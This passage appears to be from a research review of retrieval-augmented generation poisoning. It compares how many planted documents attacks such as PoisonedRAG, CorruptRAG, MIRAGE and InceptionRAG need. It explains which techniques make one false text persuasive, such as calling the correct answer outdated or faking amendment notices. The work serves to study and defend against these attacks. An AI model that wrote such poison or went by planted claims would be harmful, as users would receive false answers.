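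Dahal and Xiong's tests on Natural Questions show a similar pattern. With one poisoned text, 42% of answers endorsed the target. With five, the expected rate would be 93% if all five reached the model and acted independently. The measured rate was 59%, or 84% if every answer the judging model marked as uncertain was really an endorsement.

A genuine text's weight may be only about a quarter because many retrieved texts do not address the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used GPT-4o-mini to count how many of the top five texts in an unpoisoned system supported the correct answer to each of 50 Natural Questions items. Only a few questions had four such texts, and most had fewer than three. A poisoned text always addresses the question, so one poisoned text among five may make up a third, a half or all of the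 texts that offer any answer.

The share of poison can also be measured in words. Zou and colleagues aimed for false statements of about 30 words, while the passages in their large Wikipedia base contain 100, so one poisoned text in five made up much less than a fifth of the words. They found that longer and shorter statements worked about equally well, but they tested this with five poisoned texts for five places in the context. The context was almost entirely poison at every length, so the test is weak evidence on whether length matters when a false text appears alongside genuine ones.

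### Whether poison must outnumber the correct texts

Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks like the one in *PoisonedRAG* work only when the poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that give the correct answer. Their case against the practicality of such attacks rests on roughly these premises:

1. When retrieved texts conflict, the model gives the answer that more of them support.
2. For many questions, the retriever also finds texts that support the correct answer.
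3. An attacker who plants ordinary false statements must therefore plant more of them than there are correct texts in the context.
4. Planting that many is expensive and makes the attack easier to detect.

They do not state the first premise explicitly, but the third depends on something like it. They conclude that a practical attack must work with one text, and they propose an attack whose text also discredits the correct answer.

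Their count of supporting texts supports the second premise but weakens the fourth. If most questions have at most two correct texts among the top five, three poisoned texts are usually enough for a majority. The count gives no reason to think that getting a majority normally takes a large effort, though placing three texts may well be harder than placing one.

The model does not always follow the majority of the texts it reads. When three of the five texts are poisoned, they outnumber the correct ones on every question, so a model that followed the majority would always give the target answer. In Zou and colleagues' test, the model gave it on 75% to 91% of the questions. Part of the shortfall may occur because some poisoned texts mention the correct answer. For example, one said that a certain ion, "typically known as the acetate ion", now had another name, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate".

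The third premise is that poisoned texts must outnumber correct ones for an attack to succeed. A single poisoned text can do so only if no correct text is retrieved. Zhang and colleagues planted one *PoisonedRAG* text per question and retrieved five texts. With four GPT models, the attack succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions items, 60% to 83% of HotpotQA items and 55% to 69% of MS-MARCO items. If the premise were true, the retriever would have found no correct text for any question on which the attack succeeded. That seems unlikely on HotpotQA, where Zou and colleagues' clean system answered 80% of the questions correctly from five texts, though a model can sometimes answer from what it learned in training.

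In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better test because a correct document was always available to the retriever. In each trial they took a genuine document, wrote a version with a changed fact, and added it to a knowledge base that still held the original. The documents were long and came from biomedical literature, financial reports and coverage of recent events. The attacker did not know the user's question. When the retriever returned five documents and the false version was among them, the model gave the attacker's claim in 78% of the biomedical cases, 96% of the financial ones and 75% of those about events. The question was about the original document, so the retriever probably fetched that too in most cases, and the false version then did not outnumber the correct documents.

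These false documents had been rewritten many times to make them persuasive, so plainer ones might still need a majority. But Chen and colleagues also adapted the *PoisonedRAG* method to the same conditions, again with one document. When the retriever fetched that document, the attack succeeded in 56%, 89% and 54% of cases. Ordinary false statements therefore do not seem to need a majority either.

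Still, there is good evidence that attacks succeed less often when there are enough correct texts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, added them to the knowledge base, and raised the retrieval depth from five to ten. The table shows how often one *PoisonedRAG* text succeeded before and after these changes, and what the weighted-share model would predict if the extra texts had been typical genuine ones.

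| Questions | One poisoned text in five | Predicted for one in ten | Measured with five correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% | 50% | 14% |
| HotpotQA | 83% | 68% | 1% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% | 50% | 17% |

If ordinary genuine texts had halved the poison's share of the context, the attack should still have succeeded on about half to two thirds of the questions. The texts actually added weakened the attack far more, presumably because each one stated the correct answer. A text that answers the question evidently has much more influence than one that merely resembles it. The majority claim is therefore wrong that poison must be in the majority to succeed, but right about which texts compete with it. For ordinary false statements, the number of texts that contradict them matters more than the total number of texts in the context.

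### One poisoned document among more genuine ones

Retrieving more texts makes a fixed amount of poison a smaller share of the context, but it also gives the poison more chances to enter the context. Chen and colleagues measured both effects by varying k in their biomedical test. Each overall rate in the table is the product of the two measured rates.

| | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
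| Highest possible context share | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| *MIRAGE* document retrieved | 75.7% | 85.9% | 95.1% |
| Success when retrieved | 78.3% | 68.1% | 62.8% |
| Success over all questions | 59.3% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| *PoisonedRAG* document retrieved | 69.6% | 84.3% | 93.0% |
| Success when retrieved | 56.3% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| Success over all questions | 39.2% | 38.9% | 40.1% |

For both attacks the two effects almost exactly cancelled, so a user asking one of these questions was about as likely to receive the false claim with 20 documents in the context as with five. Retrieving more texts did reduce the attack's success in Zou and colleagues' tests, because nearly all of their poison already reached the model at k = 5, so any further texts were mostly clean. Retrieving more texts therefore protects a system only if the poison ranks high enough to appear in a short list.

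Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success of retrieved false documents to dilution by genuine evidence. The k = 20 figures also include questions for which the false document ranked between sixth and twentieth, and these may have many closely matching genuine documents. This difference cannot easily explain the whole decline. If the added documents had not reduced the *MIRAGE* attack's success on questions where the false document already ranked in the top five, the attack would have succeeded on only about 2% of the newly included questions.

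The decline is also more gradual than the weighted-share model predicts. When fitted to the *MIRAGE* rate at k = 5, the model predicts 43% at k = 20, but the measured rate is 63%. For the adapted *PoisonedRAG* attack, it predicts 21%, but the measured rate is 43%. Documents lower in the ranking probably carry less weight than those near the top, since fewer of them concern the fact in question. Nineteen loosely related documents therefore offer less protection against one false document than its 5% share of the context suggests.

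### Adding poison after retrieval has saturated

In most budget experiments, a larger N can help an attacker by making it more likely that at least one poisoned text reaches the model, by increasing the number of false texts in the context, and by pushing genuine texts out. An experiment by He on British building regulations, reported in a master's thesis in November 2026, comes close to isolating the effect of having more false texts in the context.

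He registered the hypotheses and tests on 4 October 2026, before the first attack. The system was LightRAG, which retrieves passages of text and facts from a graph that a language model has extracted from them. It searched 850 passages of official guidance and could pass 20 of them to the model. The answers were values such as the minimum width of an escape stair, so the planted value and the correct one were easy to tell apart. At budgets of one, three and five planted texts, each larger set included the smaller ones. He ran each question three times at each budget.

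The retriever always found the planted text, even when there was only one, but the attack still succeeded more often as the number of planted texts grew. The next table averages the results from the two halves of the experiment and also shows the make-up of the sources the answers cited.

| Poisoned texts per question | Planted texts cited | Other sources cited | Poisoned share of citations | Correct value lost | Strict ASR |
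|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 23% | 37% | 13% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 32% | 48% | 16% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 42% | 61% | 24% |

Better retrieval cannot explain the rise, because retrieval had no room left to improve. Displacement is also an unlikely explanation, since the answers cited about twice as many genuine sources at a budget of five as at a budget of one. The evidence did contain more false texts, and they made up a larger share of it. Because the number and the share rose together, the experiment cannot show which was responsible. Separating them would require adding genuine texts at the same rate as false ones.

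The increase is unlikely to be noise. He used Page's test to check whether results for the same questions tended to rise in a predicted order, here from one text to three to five. None of 50,000 random shuffles of the budgets within questions produced a trend as strong as the one in the real data. At a budget of five, the model gave the attacker's value in at least two of three runs for 33 of the 150 questions. If the true success rate were 10%, the threshold he had set, the chance of 33 or more successes would be about 1 in 85,000.

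The cited sources are only a proxy for what the model read. With 20 passages in the context, the texts planted for one question would make up 5% of them at a budget of one and 25% at a budget of five, if the context contained no other poison. It might have contained some, because each half of the experiment poisoned 75 questions in the same knowledge base. The total number of planted texts therefore rose from 75 to 375, or from 8% to 31% of all passages. On untargeted questions, which were asked to check for spillover, accuracy was 4 points lower at a budget of five than in the clean system, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Poison meant for other questions could explain a little of the 24-point rise in lost correct values, but probably not most of it.

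False statements could also have reached the model through the descriptions in LightRAG's graph, which the citation counts leave out. But the attack also worked without the graph. In He's test with text search alone, five planted texts per question still reduced accuracy from 92% to 71% of the questions answered.

Treating each poisoned text as a separate chance of success fits these results badly. Starting from a success rate of 13% with one text, that formula predicts 35% with three and 51% with five, about twice the measured rates. It may have worked well for Zou and colleagues' test because each new poisoned text there removed a genuine one. The system in He's study kept its genuine evidence, and adding poisoned texts raised the success rate less. The weighted-share model comes closer if the cited sources stand in for the context, predicting 20% with three texts and 28% with five. It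 then gives each genuine source almost twice the weight of a poisoned one, compared with about a quarter of the weight in *PoisonedRAG*. That reversal may reflect the official guidance, which usually states the required value outright, as well as a newer model and He's stricter scoring rule.

Strict ASR rose more after the third text than before it, whereas in Zou and colleagues' test most of the gain came early. The rise from one text to three was only about four questions in 150, so it is uncertain whether the gain really sped up. That pattern would make sense, however, if a model with clear correct evidence is mostly unaffected by a single contradicting text and relies less on that evidence only when several texts agree in contradicting it.

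## Repetition and independent support

In He's experiment on building regulations, extra poisoned texts raised the attack's success rate even though the system already found the first one every time. All the texts came from one attacker, so the later ones gave no new reason to accept the planted value, and a reader who knew this would ignore them. The extra texts often still influence a language model's answer, and the size of this effect depends on the wording, the number of copies and what the model would have answered without any poisoned text.

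### What five matching texts are worth

Suppose five texts in Tarrow's knowledge base date the footbridge to 1950. If four of them copy the fifth word for word, they are repetition. If they restate it in other words, they are paraphrases. If five people each checked a different record and wrote down what they found, the texts are independent corroboration. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) adds collusion, in which several outlets agree on a false claim without copying one another. Colluding texts falsely appear independent, as do five different articles that an attacker writes around one false date. In medicine, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) counts evidence as independent only if it comes from a different underlying study, so a follow-up report on the same trial doesn't qualify.

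A careful reader discounts texts according to how far they share their errors. If k reports have normally distributed errors of equal variance, and any two errors have correlation ρ, a standard result that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* makes them worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. The correlation is 0 for unrelated sources and 1 for exact copies.

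| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 2 reports | 5 reports | 10 reports | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Diminishing returns can therefore reflect correct reasoning, since each further overlapping source adds less evidence. Whether the sources are independent can make a large difference to how much confidence is justified. If a text of this kind is right 65% of the time and the reader starts undecided between two dates, five independent texts that say 1950 justify 96% confidence in that date, while five copies of one text justify only 65%.

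Copied and independent reports may look the same. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule that uses only the reports' content can be right for both. Two matching reports that are each 65% reliable justify 78% confidence if they are independent and 65% if one copies the other. A reader who can't tell which is the case has to give the same figure either way, so it will be wrong in at least one case.

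Some current models weight repeated reports almost perfectly when told how strongly the reports depend on each other. Shao and colleagues gave models puzzles in which two sources issued three yes-or-no reports each, and stated the reports' reliability and the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source were worth exactly 1.70 independent ones. (The formula above gives a slightly higher figure because it assumes normal errors.) Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64, and at 2.9 even when the three were perfect copies. GPT-6 Luna stayed close to the starting probability and weighted them at only 0.67. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the difference. A retrieval system rarely tells the model how its documents depend on one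 another, so these results show what a model can do with that information rather than what it does in ordinary use.

### Whether models count texts or sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of repeating a text separately from the effect of adding a source. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, one from a government body and one from a social media user. They then strengthened the social media side. Showing its table twice under different usernames shifted the models' preference by an average of 34 points, showing it twice under the same username shifted it by 30, and putting both usernames on a single table shifted it by 6. Nearly all of the shift therefore came from repeating the table rather than from adding a second source.

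How a system splits its documents can have a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words of supporting text either as one record or as four. When the words came from a single document, splitting them raised the probability share of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 points. When they came from four separate documents, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The two effects are about the same size, which suggests that the models responded mainly to how the text was divided into records. An operator who stores documents as short passages could therefore increase the influence of one poisoned document even if the attacker adds nothing.

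Metales and colleagues tested claims about invented people, about whom a model can have no prior knowledge. They showed four models one or more news reports of a false claim and asked whether it was true. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted. For the last column, they added a note that all three reports were reprints of a single wire story.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies with note |
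|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 55 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 78 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 86 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

For the two small models, three copies were far more convincing than one report, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every lie after one report, so extra copies could add little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact copies were only slightly more convincing than one report, but it accepted every lie that came in three wordings. Different wording doesn't reliably indicate separate reporting, because an attacker can easily reword a text.

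The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject too much, though its response looks like careful reading. Three reprints of one story provide only as much evidence as one report, and the model accepted 64% of lies when given one unlabelled report. With the note, it accepted no lies but also rejected every true claim about invented people, so the note seems to have worked as a warning.

The number of outlets also mattered more here than in the test by Schuster and colleagues. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Small models may therefore respond to both repeated text and different outlet names. Invented names would work as well as real ones, since well-known names such as Reuters and the BBC did not raise acceptance.

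### Paraphrases against distinct documents in GroupQA

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with 15,058 web documents that argue for one side or the other. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the documents came from Google searches for statements of both answers. Two other models labelled each document's stance. A question has about nine documents on average, split almost evenly between the sides, and the tested model sees the most relevant paragraph from each document.

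To measure the effect of quantity, Naphade first recorded a model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed it. The documents were distinct in one condition and rewordings of a single document in the other. The results come from a random subset of 200 questions. The flip threshold is the mean number of documents needed to reverse an answer, among only the answers that reversed.

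| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Flip threshold, distinct | Flipped by paraphrases | Flip threshold, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped 6 to 12 percentage points more answers in every model, but their threshold, the mean number of documents needed to flip an answer, was also higher. Both can be true because the threshold leaves out questions whose answers never flipped. An answer that flips only at the sixth paraphrase therefore raises both the flip rate and the mean.

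This selection effect could account for the whole difference in thresholds. Per 100 questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B's flips took a total of about 103 texts with distinct documents and about 154 with paraphrases. If every question that flipped with distinct documents would have flipped after the same number of paraphrases, the nine or so additional flips with paraphrases took the remaining 51 texts, or nearly six each. The same calculation gives between five and nine texts per additional flip for the other models, all within the limit of ten. However, Naphade also found that one or two distinct documents flipped more of Llama-3.1-70B's answers than the same number of paraphrases, and that paraphrases overtook them as more texts were added. So some of the delay is probably real, although repetition can't explain a gap at one document, since nothing has been repeated yet.

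The late flips also cast doubt on Naphade's conclusion that redundancy persuades more than diversity. A question has only about 4.6 distinct documents on each side, whereas a model can produce unlimited paraphrases. If the extra flips came at the sixth or seventh paraphrase, many of those questions had no sixth distinct document to compare. The higher flip rate for paraphrases may therefore partly reflect their greater number, although being able to produce more text still helps an attacker.

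The threshold of 1.3 also covers only the answers that flipped, so it doesn't show how many texts would change a typical answer. About a third of answers stayed the same even with all the distinct documents available. Most of the flips came with the first document. For Llama-3.1-70B, the mean of 1.27 implies that at least 73% did, which left few easily changed answers for later documents to flip.

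Repetition flipped fewer answers when Naphade started the model with one document on each side. In Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of adding paraphrases then shrank faster than the effect of adding distinct documents, though in smaller models paraphrases sometimes still had more effect. A poisoned knowledge base that still contains good genuine texts resembles this balanced case more than the one-sided test in the table.

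Repetition also seems to help little when the text is correct and nothing contradicts it. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compares up to five copies of a correct document with the same number of paraphrases or of documents from different genres. Liu and colleagues report that in a comparison of this kind by Ross and colleagues, which used fictional questions, copies and paraphrases barely raised the rate of correct answers, while diverse documents raised it a lot. A model has no earlier answer to a question about a fictional fact, so one clear document may be as effective as repeated ones.

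### When more copies weaken the effect

When a model abandons a correct answer after being told that others disagree, researchers often compare this to human conformity. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, suspected that much of the effect came from the repeated wrong answer, so they tested repetition without attributing the answer to anyone. A model answered a multiple-choice question, read some inserted lines, and answered again. After reading six lines that only stated a wrong answer, six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. They abandoned 57.4% when the lines were attributed to numbered people, 79.4% when the lines were attributed to a panel of experts, and 10.3% after a simple request to check the answer.

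They then varied the number of lines, using two of the models and two sets of exam questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models abandoned.

| How the wrong answer appears | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bare statement repeated | 91.6 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 74.7 |
| A different named speaker on each line | 51.3 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 62.7 |

One bare statement had a larger effect than any number of named speakers, and each additional copy of it reduced that effect. Adding a second speaker raised the effect by 16 points and a third raised it by 1, but going from three to six lowered it by 6. Hu and Qu treat the result as a ranking of the two conditions, not as a reliable dose curve. They suggest that one line reads as a useful hint, while many identical lines start to look like interference. In their larger experiment, six paraphrased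 statements did about as well as six identical ones (65.9%), so identical wording may not be the problem. However, the paraphrases were still very short and all named the same option, so they may have looked almost as odd.

The small models in the experiment by Metales and colleagues followed a similar path after an initial rise, with acceptance peaking at three copies and falling by about 30 to 40 points at ten. Prompt length alone does not explain the fall for phi4, because three copies hidden among seven unrelated reports worked as well as three on their own. But Llama 3.2 accepted fewer lies in that longer prompt, so length may explain much of its decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no fall. An attacker who plants many identical copies may therefore do worse against some models than one who plants three, and a filter for near-copies might also remove them.

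### One false claim spread over five documents

Poisoned texts don't each have to make the whole case for a false claim. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread one such claim over five documents, most of which revealed little when read alone. They tested 108 configurations of a RAG system and estimated the average effect of each setting. The table compares these effects, in percentage points, with those from their earlier study of direct poisoning.

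| Change to the system | Direct poisoning | Claim spread over five documents |
|---|---|---|
| Depth from 2 to 5: poison present in the context | +9 | +14 |
| Depth from 2 to 5: attack success rate | at most about 4 either way | +7.6 |
| Adding a clean second database: attack success rate | −4.4 | −8.4 |
| Poisoning the second database too: attack success rate | +6.2 | +11.0 |

The distributed attack was more sensitive to each of these changes. Pereira and colleagues conclude that it works by accumulation, with several weak texts supporting each other when they appear together. The figures fit that account but don't establish it. Retrieving five texts instead of two also makes the model more likely to see any poison, which could produce much of the rise in success. The researchers always used five poisoned documents, so the experiment doesn't show how success changes with the number of pieces.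 Measuring that would require comparing answers when one, two or more of the five reached the model.

As with direct poisoning, adding a second database and poisoning it as well almost cancelled out, for a net rise of 2.6 points.

### How prior belief moves the threshold

A model's prior belief is the probability it gives to each answer before it reads any documents. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured these probabilities, then had a tool or a user propose an answer and measured them again. They describe the result with the equation

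log(final odds) = w × log(prior odds) + e

where the odds compare the proposed answer with an alternative, e is the push from the evidence, and w is the weight the model keeps on its prior belief. A rational reader has w = 1. On arithmetic problems, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so they discounted their own earlier view as soon as someone proposed another answer.

The weight w can change how much poison an attacker needs. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that Tarrow's footbridge opened in 1931 rather than 1950. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6, so the evidence for 1950 must exceed 4.6 if w = 1, but 1.8 if w = 0.4. If each poisoned text added 1 to the total, the attacker would need five texts at the higher weight and two at the lower. With prior odds of 4 to 1, the attacker would need two and one. Real thresholds will not follow this arithmetic exactly, since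 Kawada and Kellis found that successive pieces of evidence have less combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Their experiments also used proposed answers, not retrieved documents.

A false answer is also more persuasive when the model already gives it a higher probability. In one of their examples, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is actually 127. If the model was already likely to make that mistake, the calculator's error is more persuasive than an equally wrong number the model would never have produced. Hu and Qu found a modest difference of this kind. Repeating the model's own most likely wrong option overturned 66.5% of correct answers, compared with 60.7% for a randomly chosen wrong option.

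Metales and colleagues found that existing knowledge can protect models against poisoned facts. After three copies of a lie that contradicted a well-known fact, phi4 accepted it 24% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%. For lies about invented people, the rates were 90%, 100% and 76%. The models resisted genuine updates to known facts about as strongly, accepting only 11 to 39% of them after three copies, so they were no better at spotting falsehoods about well-known facts. Poisoning answers about obscure or recent subjects, or about a private company's documents that the model has never seen, should therefore take fewer texts.

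Repetition can overturn a correct answer even when a model is highly confident in it. In the conformity study, when models gave their correct answer a probability above 99%, the bare repeated statement overturned it in 52 to 70% of cases.

### Whether larger models need more poison

Naphade reports that larger models hold to their prior beliefs more firmly. The measure is the average change, in either direction, in the probability of "yes" once the model reads all the documents for a question. Across ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the fitted curve was

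change = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

The relationship with model size is weak. Doubling a model's size lowers the predicted change by about 6.5%, and the fit explains less than half of the variation between models (R² = 0.47). It predicts a change of 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Yet Naphade also reports a change of only 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and describes an 8-billion-parameter model as about ten times more changeable. The figures for both models nearly match the changes in their average probability of "yes", where rises on some questions cancel falls on others. The tenfold difference therefore probably does not reflect how far individual answers moved.

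The flip rates also show little effect of model size. Distinct documents reversed 63% of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and 68% of the 8-billion-parameter model's. For the answers that changed, the larger model needed slightly fewer documents.

Other experiments show no general rule for how model size affects susceptibility. Hu and Qu found that repeating a bare statement overturned 62% of correct answers in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% at 3 billion and 92% at 7 billion, but only 42% in Gemma 2, the largest model they tested, with 9 billion. Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models on eight kinds of problem and found that models of the same size could differ on the same problems, and that the ranking of models changed with the subject.

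## When one poisoned document is enough

Extra poisoned texts can only help the attacker on questions where the first one failed. If the first text succeeds almost every time, the success rate stays flat however many more the attacker plants. On a graph, this ceiling effect looks the same as the plateau that appears when poisoned texts have filled every retrieval place.

### Two reasons for a flat curve

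Zhang and colleagues came close to this ceiling with CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single text per question. On HotpotQA, with GPT-4o-mini and k = 5, it succeeded on 98% of questions. The poisoned text took one of the five places in the context, and filling the other four with poison could have raised the success rate by at most about two percentage points.

Changing the number of retrieved texts, k, can help separate the two causes. If the plateau occurs because planted texts already fill every retrieval slot, a larger k lets in more of them, and success can rise again as more are planted, as it did in Zou and colleagues' tests with k above five. If success has reached a ceiling, a larger k makes little difference. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same as k rose from 5 to 30, although its text made up only about 3% of the context at k = 30.

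A ceiling also depends on how hard the test is. When Zhang and colleagues added correct texts, CorruptRAG's success fell to between 72% and 81%, which left at most 19 to 28 points for more poison to add. They never planted a second poisoned text, so we don't know how much it would have added.

### What makes a single text persuasive

Suppose four texts in Tarrow's knowledge base give Tuesday as the market day, and a fifth gives Thursday. If the fifth contradicts the others, some of the texts must be wrong, and the four-to-one majority favours Tuesday. If the fifth reports that the market has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, all five can be right, and the four older texts no longer count against Thursday. Genuine updates take the same form, so a system that ignored such texts would soon be out of date.

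If this reasoning is right, adding correct texts should weaken a text that simply asserts a false answer much more than one that also explains away the correct answer, for example by calling it outdated. CorruptRAG's texts explain it away, while *PoisonedRAG*'s mostly just assert the false answer. The table compares one text of each kind, with GPT-4o-mini, before and after Zhang and colleagues added the correct texts.

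| Questions | *PoisonedRAG* text, before | After | CorruptRAG text, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% | 14% | 97% | 80% |
| HotpotQA | 83% | 1% | 98% | 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% | 17% | 92% | 72% |

Retrieval doesn't explain the gap, because the retriever found at least 95% of both kinds of text before the change. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on a particular trigger word. When the experimenters removed four key words from the CorruptRAG texts, one at a time, the success rate stayed at 90% or more.

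The formula for separate chances gives a rough estimate of how many plain texts match one persuasive text. Before the change, one CorruptRAG text would have matched three independent *PoisonedRAG* texts on Natural Questions and about two on the other datasets. After the change, it would have matched about 11 on Natural Questions and seven on MS-MARCO. The real numbers could differ a lot, because plain texts are not fully independent and would also push some correct texts out of the context. Still, a persuasive text seems to replace more plain ones when the correct evidence is strong.

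Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, tested which part of such a text makes the attack succeed. Their planted document states that the correct answer used to be right and gives an invented reason for the change. They compared it with versions that denied the correct answer or left it out, each with and without a reason. The table shows success rates on 100 Natural Questions items, with Llama-3.1-8B and k = 5.

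| Treatment of the correct answer | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 55% | 60% |
| Denied | 64% | 73% |
| Accepted as formerly right | 65% | 82% |

Mentioning the correct answer helped in every case, and helped more when the text also gave a reason. When the text gave a reason, accepting the correct answer worked better than leaving it out on 24 questions and worse on two.

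Zhao and colleagues argue that current models resist open contradiction, so an attacker does better to concede the correct answer than to deny it. Their results support this only weakly. Denying the correct answer worked better than ignoring it, and the 9-point advantage of conceding over denying could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Selecting among drafts also contributed to the 82% rate, which fell to 72% when the researchers skipped testing drafts on the attacker's own models.

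A document can also persuade by closely resembling a genuine one, as the altered documents in *MIRAGE* do. Chen and colleagues built that attack in stages on biomedical questions, and their results show that retrieval and persuasion need not improve together. Early improvements raised the share of documents retrieved from 47% to 66%, but the success rate of retrieved documents stayed near 51%. The last stage, which rewarded drafts for misleading a test model, raised that rate from 61% to 78%. Retrieval fell from 80% to 76%, but success over all questions rose from 49% to 59%.

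### Single-document results side by side

The next table compares four attacks that each plant one document per target. All the rates treat an attack as a failure if the retriever missed the planted document, and an LLM judged the answers in every study.

| Attack | Model that answers | k | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | Four GPT models | 5 | The answer contains the target answer | Natural Questions 85–97%, HotpotQA 84–98%, MS-MARCO 85–96% |
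| *MIRAGE*, one fact | GPT-4o mini | 5 | The answer supports the false claim | Biomedical 59%, financial 95.5%, events 75% |
| *ToxicRAG* | Four open models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 5 | The answer adopts the target, and the clean system's answer did not | Natural Questions 86–91%, HotpotQA 74–80%, MS-MARCO 61–63% |
| Logic hijacking | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | The answer endorses the target | Natural Questions 82%, HotpotQA 82%, MS-MARCO 40% |

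CorruptRAG comes closest to a perfect success rate with one document, but it did much worse when other researchers ran it. Zhao and colleagues tested one version on Llama-3.1-8B, where it succeeded on 65% of Natural Questions items, 49% of HotpotQA items and 60% of MS-MARCO items. In the *ToxicRAG* comparison, which used four small models, the same version succeeded on 73 to 77%, 55 to 63% and 58 to 62%, respectively. Smaller models may be less likely to follow an explanation of why an answer has changed. The scoring rule may also matter, since an answer can contain the target without endorsing it. The near-perfect rates apply only to certain models and one way of scoring, and on other systems one document failed often enough that a second could have helped.

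The same attack can succeed much more often on one model than on another. Across four open models, logic hijacking succeeded on 52% to 82% of Natural Questions items. Its lead over CorruptRAG disappeared on the largest model, Llama-3-70B, where CorruptRAG scored 78% and logic hijacking 74%. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

The lower MS-MARCO rates for *ToxicRAG* come from retrieval instead, since poison reached the model on only 66% of the questions. If an attack can succeed only when poison is in the context, this one succeeded on over 90% of those questions. The poisoned text itself had little room to improve, so a second document would have helped mainly by reaching the model on questions where the first did not.

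### A linked pair of documents

Some attacks reach a similar ceiling with two documents instead of one. *InceptionRAG* splits a false claim between a pair of linked documents. Neither states the target answer, and the model arrives at it only by combining them. In tests with k = 10 and the default model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, a single pair succeeded on more than 91% of Natural Questions items and 92% of HotpotQA items, and larger sets brought the rate close to 100%. On MS-MARCO, a single pair succeeded on 84% of questions, and adding four more documents of one of the two kinds raised this to 97%.

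The difference in gains may be a poor measure of how useful the extra documents were. On MS-MARCO, the odds of success rose about sixfold, from roughly 5:1 to 32:1. The same sixfold increase would raise a success rate of 91% only to 98%, about half the gain in percentage points, because the rate starts closer to 100%. Better retrieval explains at most about 5 of the 13 percentage points gained on MS-MARCO, because both documents in the pair already reached the model on 95% of the questions.

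The two-document attack succeeded as often as it did partly because the attacker could put each target question to the live system up to 25 times and adjust the documents in response. In the main experiment, which allowed these adjustments, the attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions items, 90% of HotpotQA items and 83% of MS-MARCO items. Without them, the rates were 50%, 65% and 22%.

The attack also needs a model that can combine the two documents. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini but 46% with Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. When a claim is split this way, an attacker may need less poison if the model reasons better.

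### Three false amendment notices

When a poisoned document explains the correct answer away as out of date, the model often repeats that explanation. Its reply may then contain both the false answer and the correct one. A measure that requires the correct answer to be absent will count this successful attack as a failure.

He found this in a small test on the building-regulation system. For each of three provisions, he planted a fabricated notice that a 2026 amendment had changed the required value. He asked about each provision three times using the main knowledge base and three times using a larger one that also held genuine amendments. All 18 answers cited the false notice and presented its value as the current requirement.

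| Provision | Real value | Planted value | How the scoring rule marked the six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
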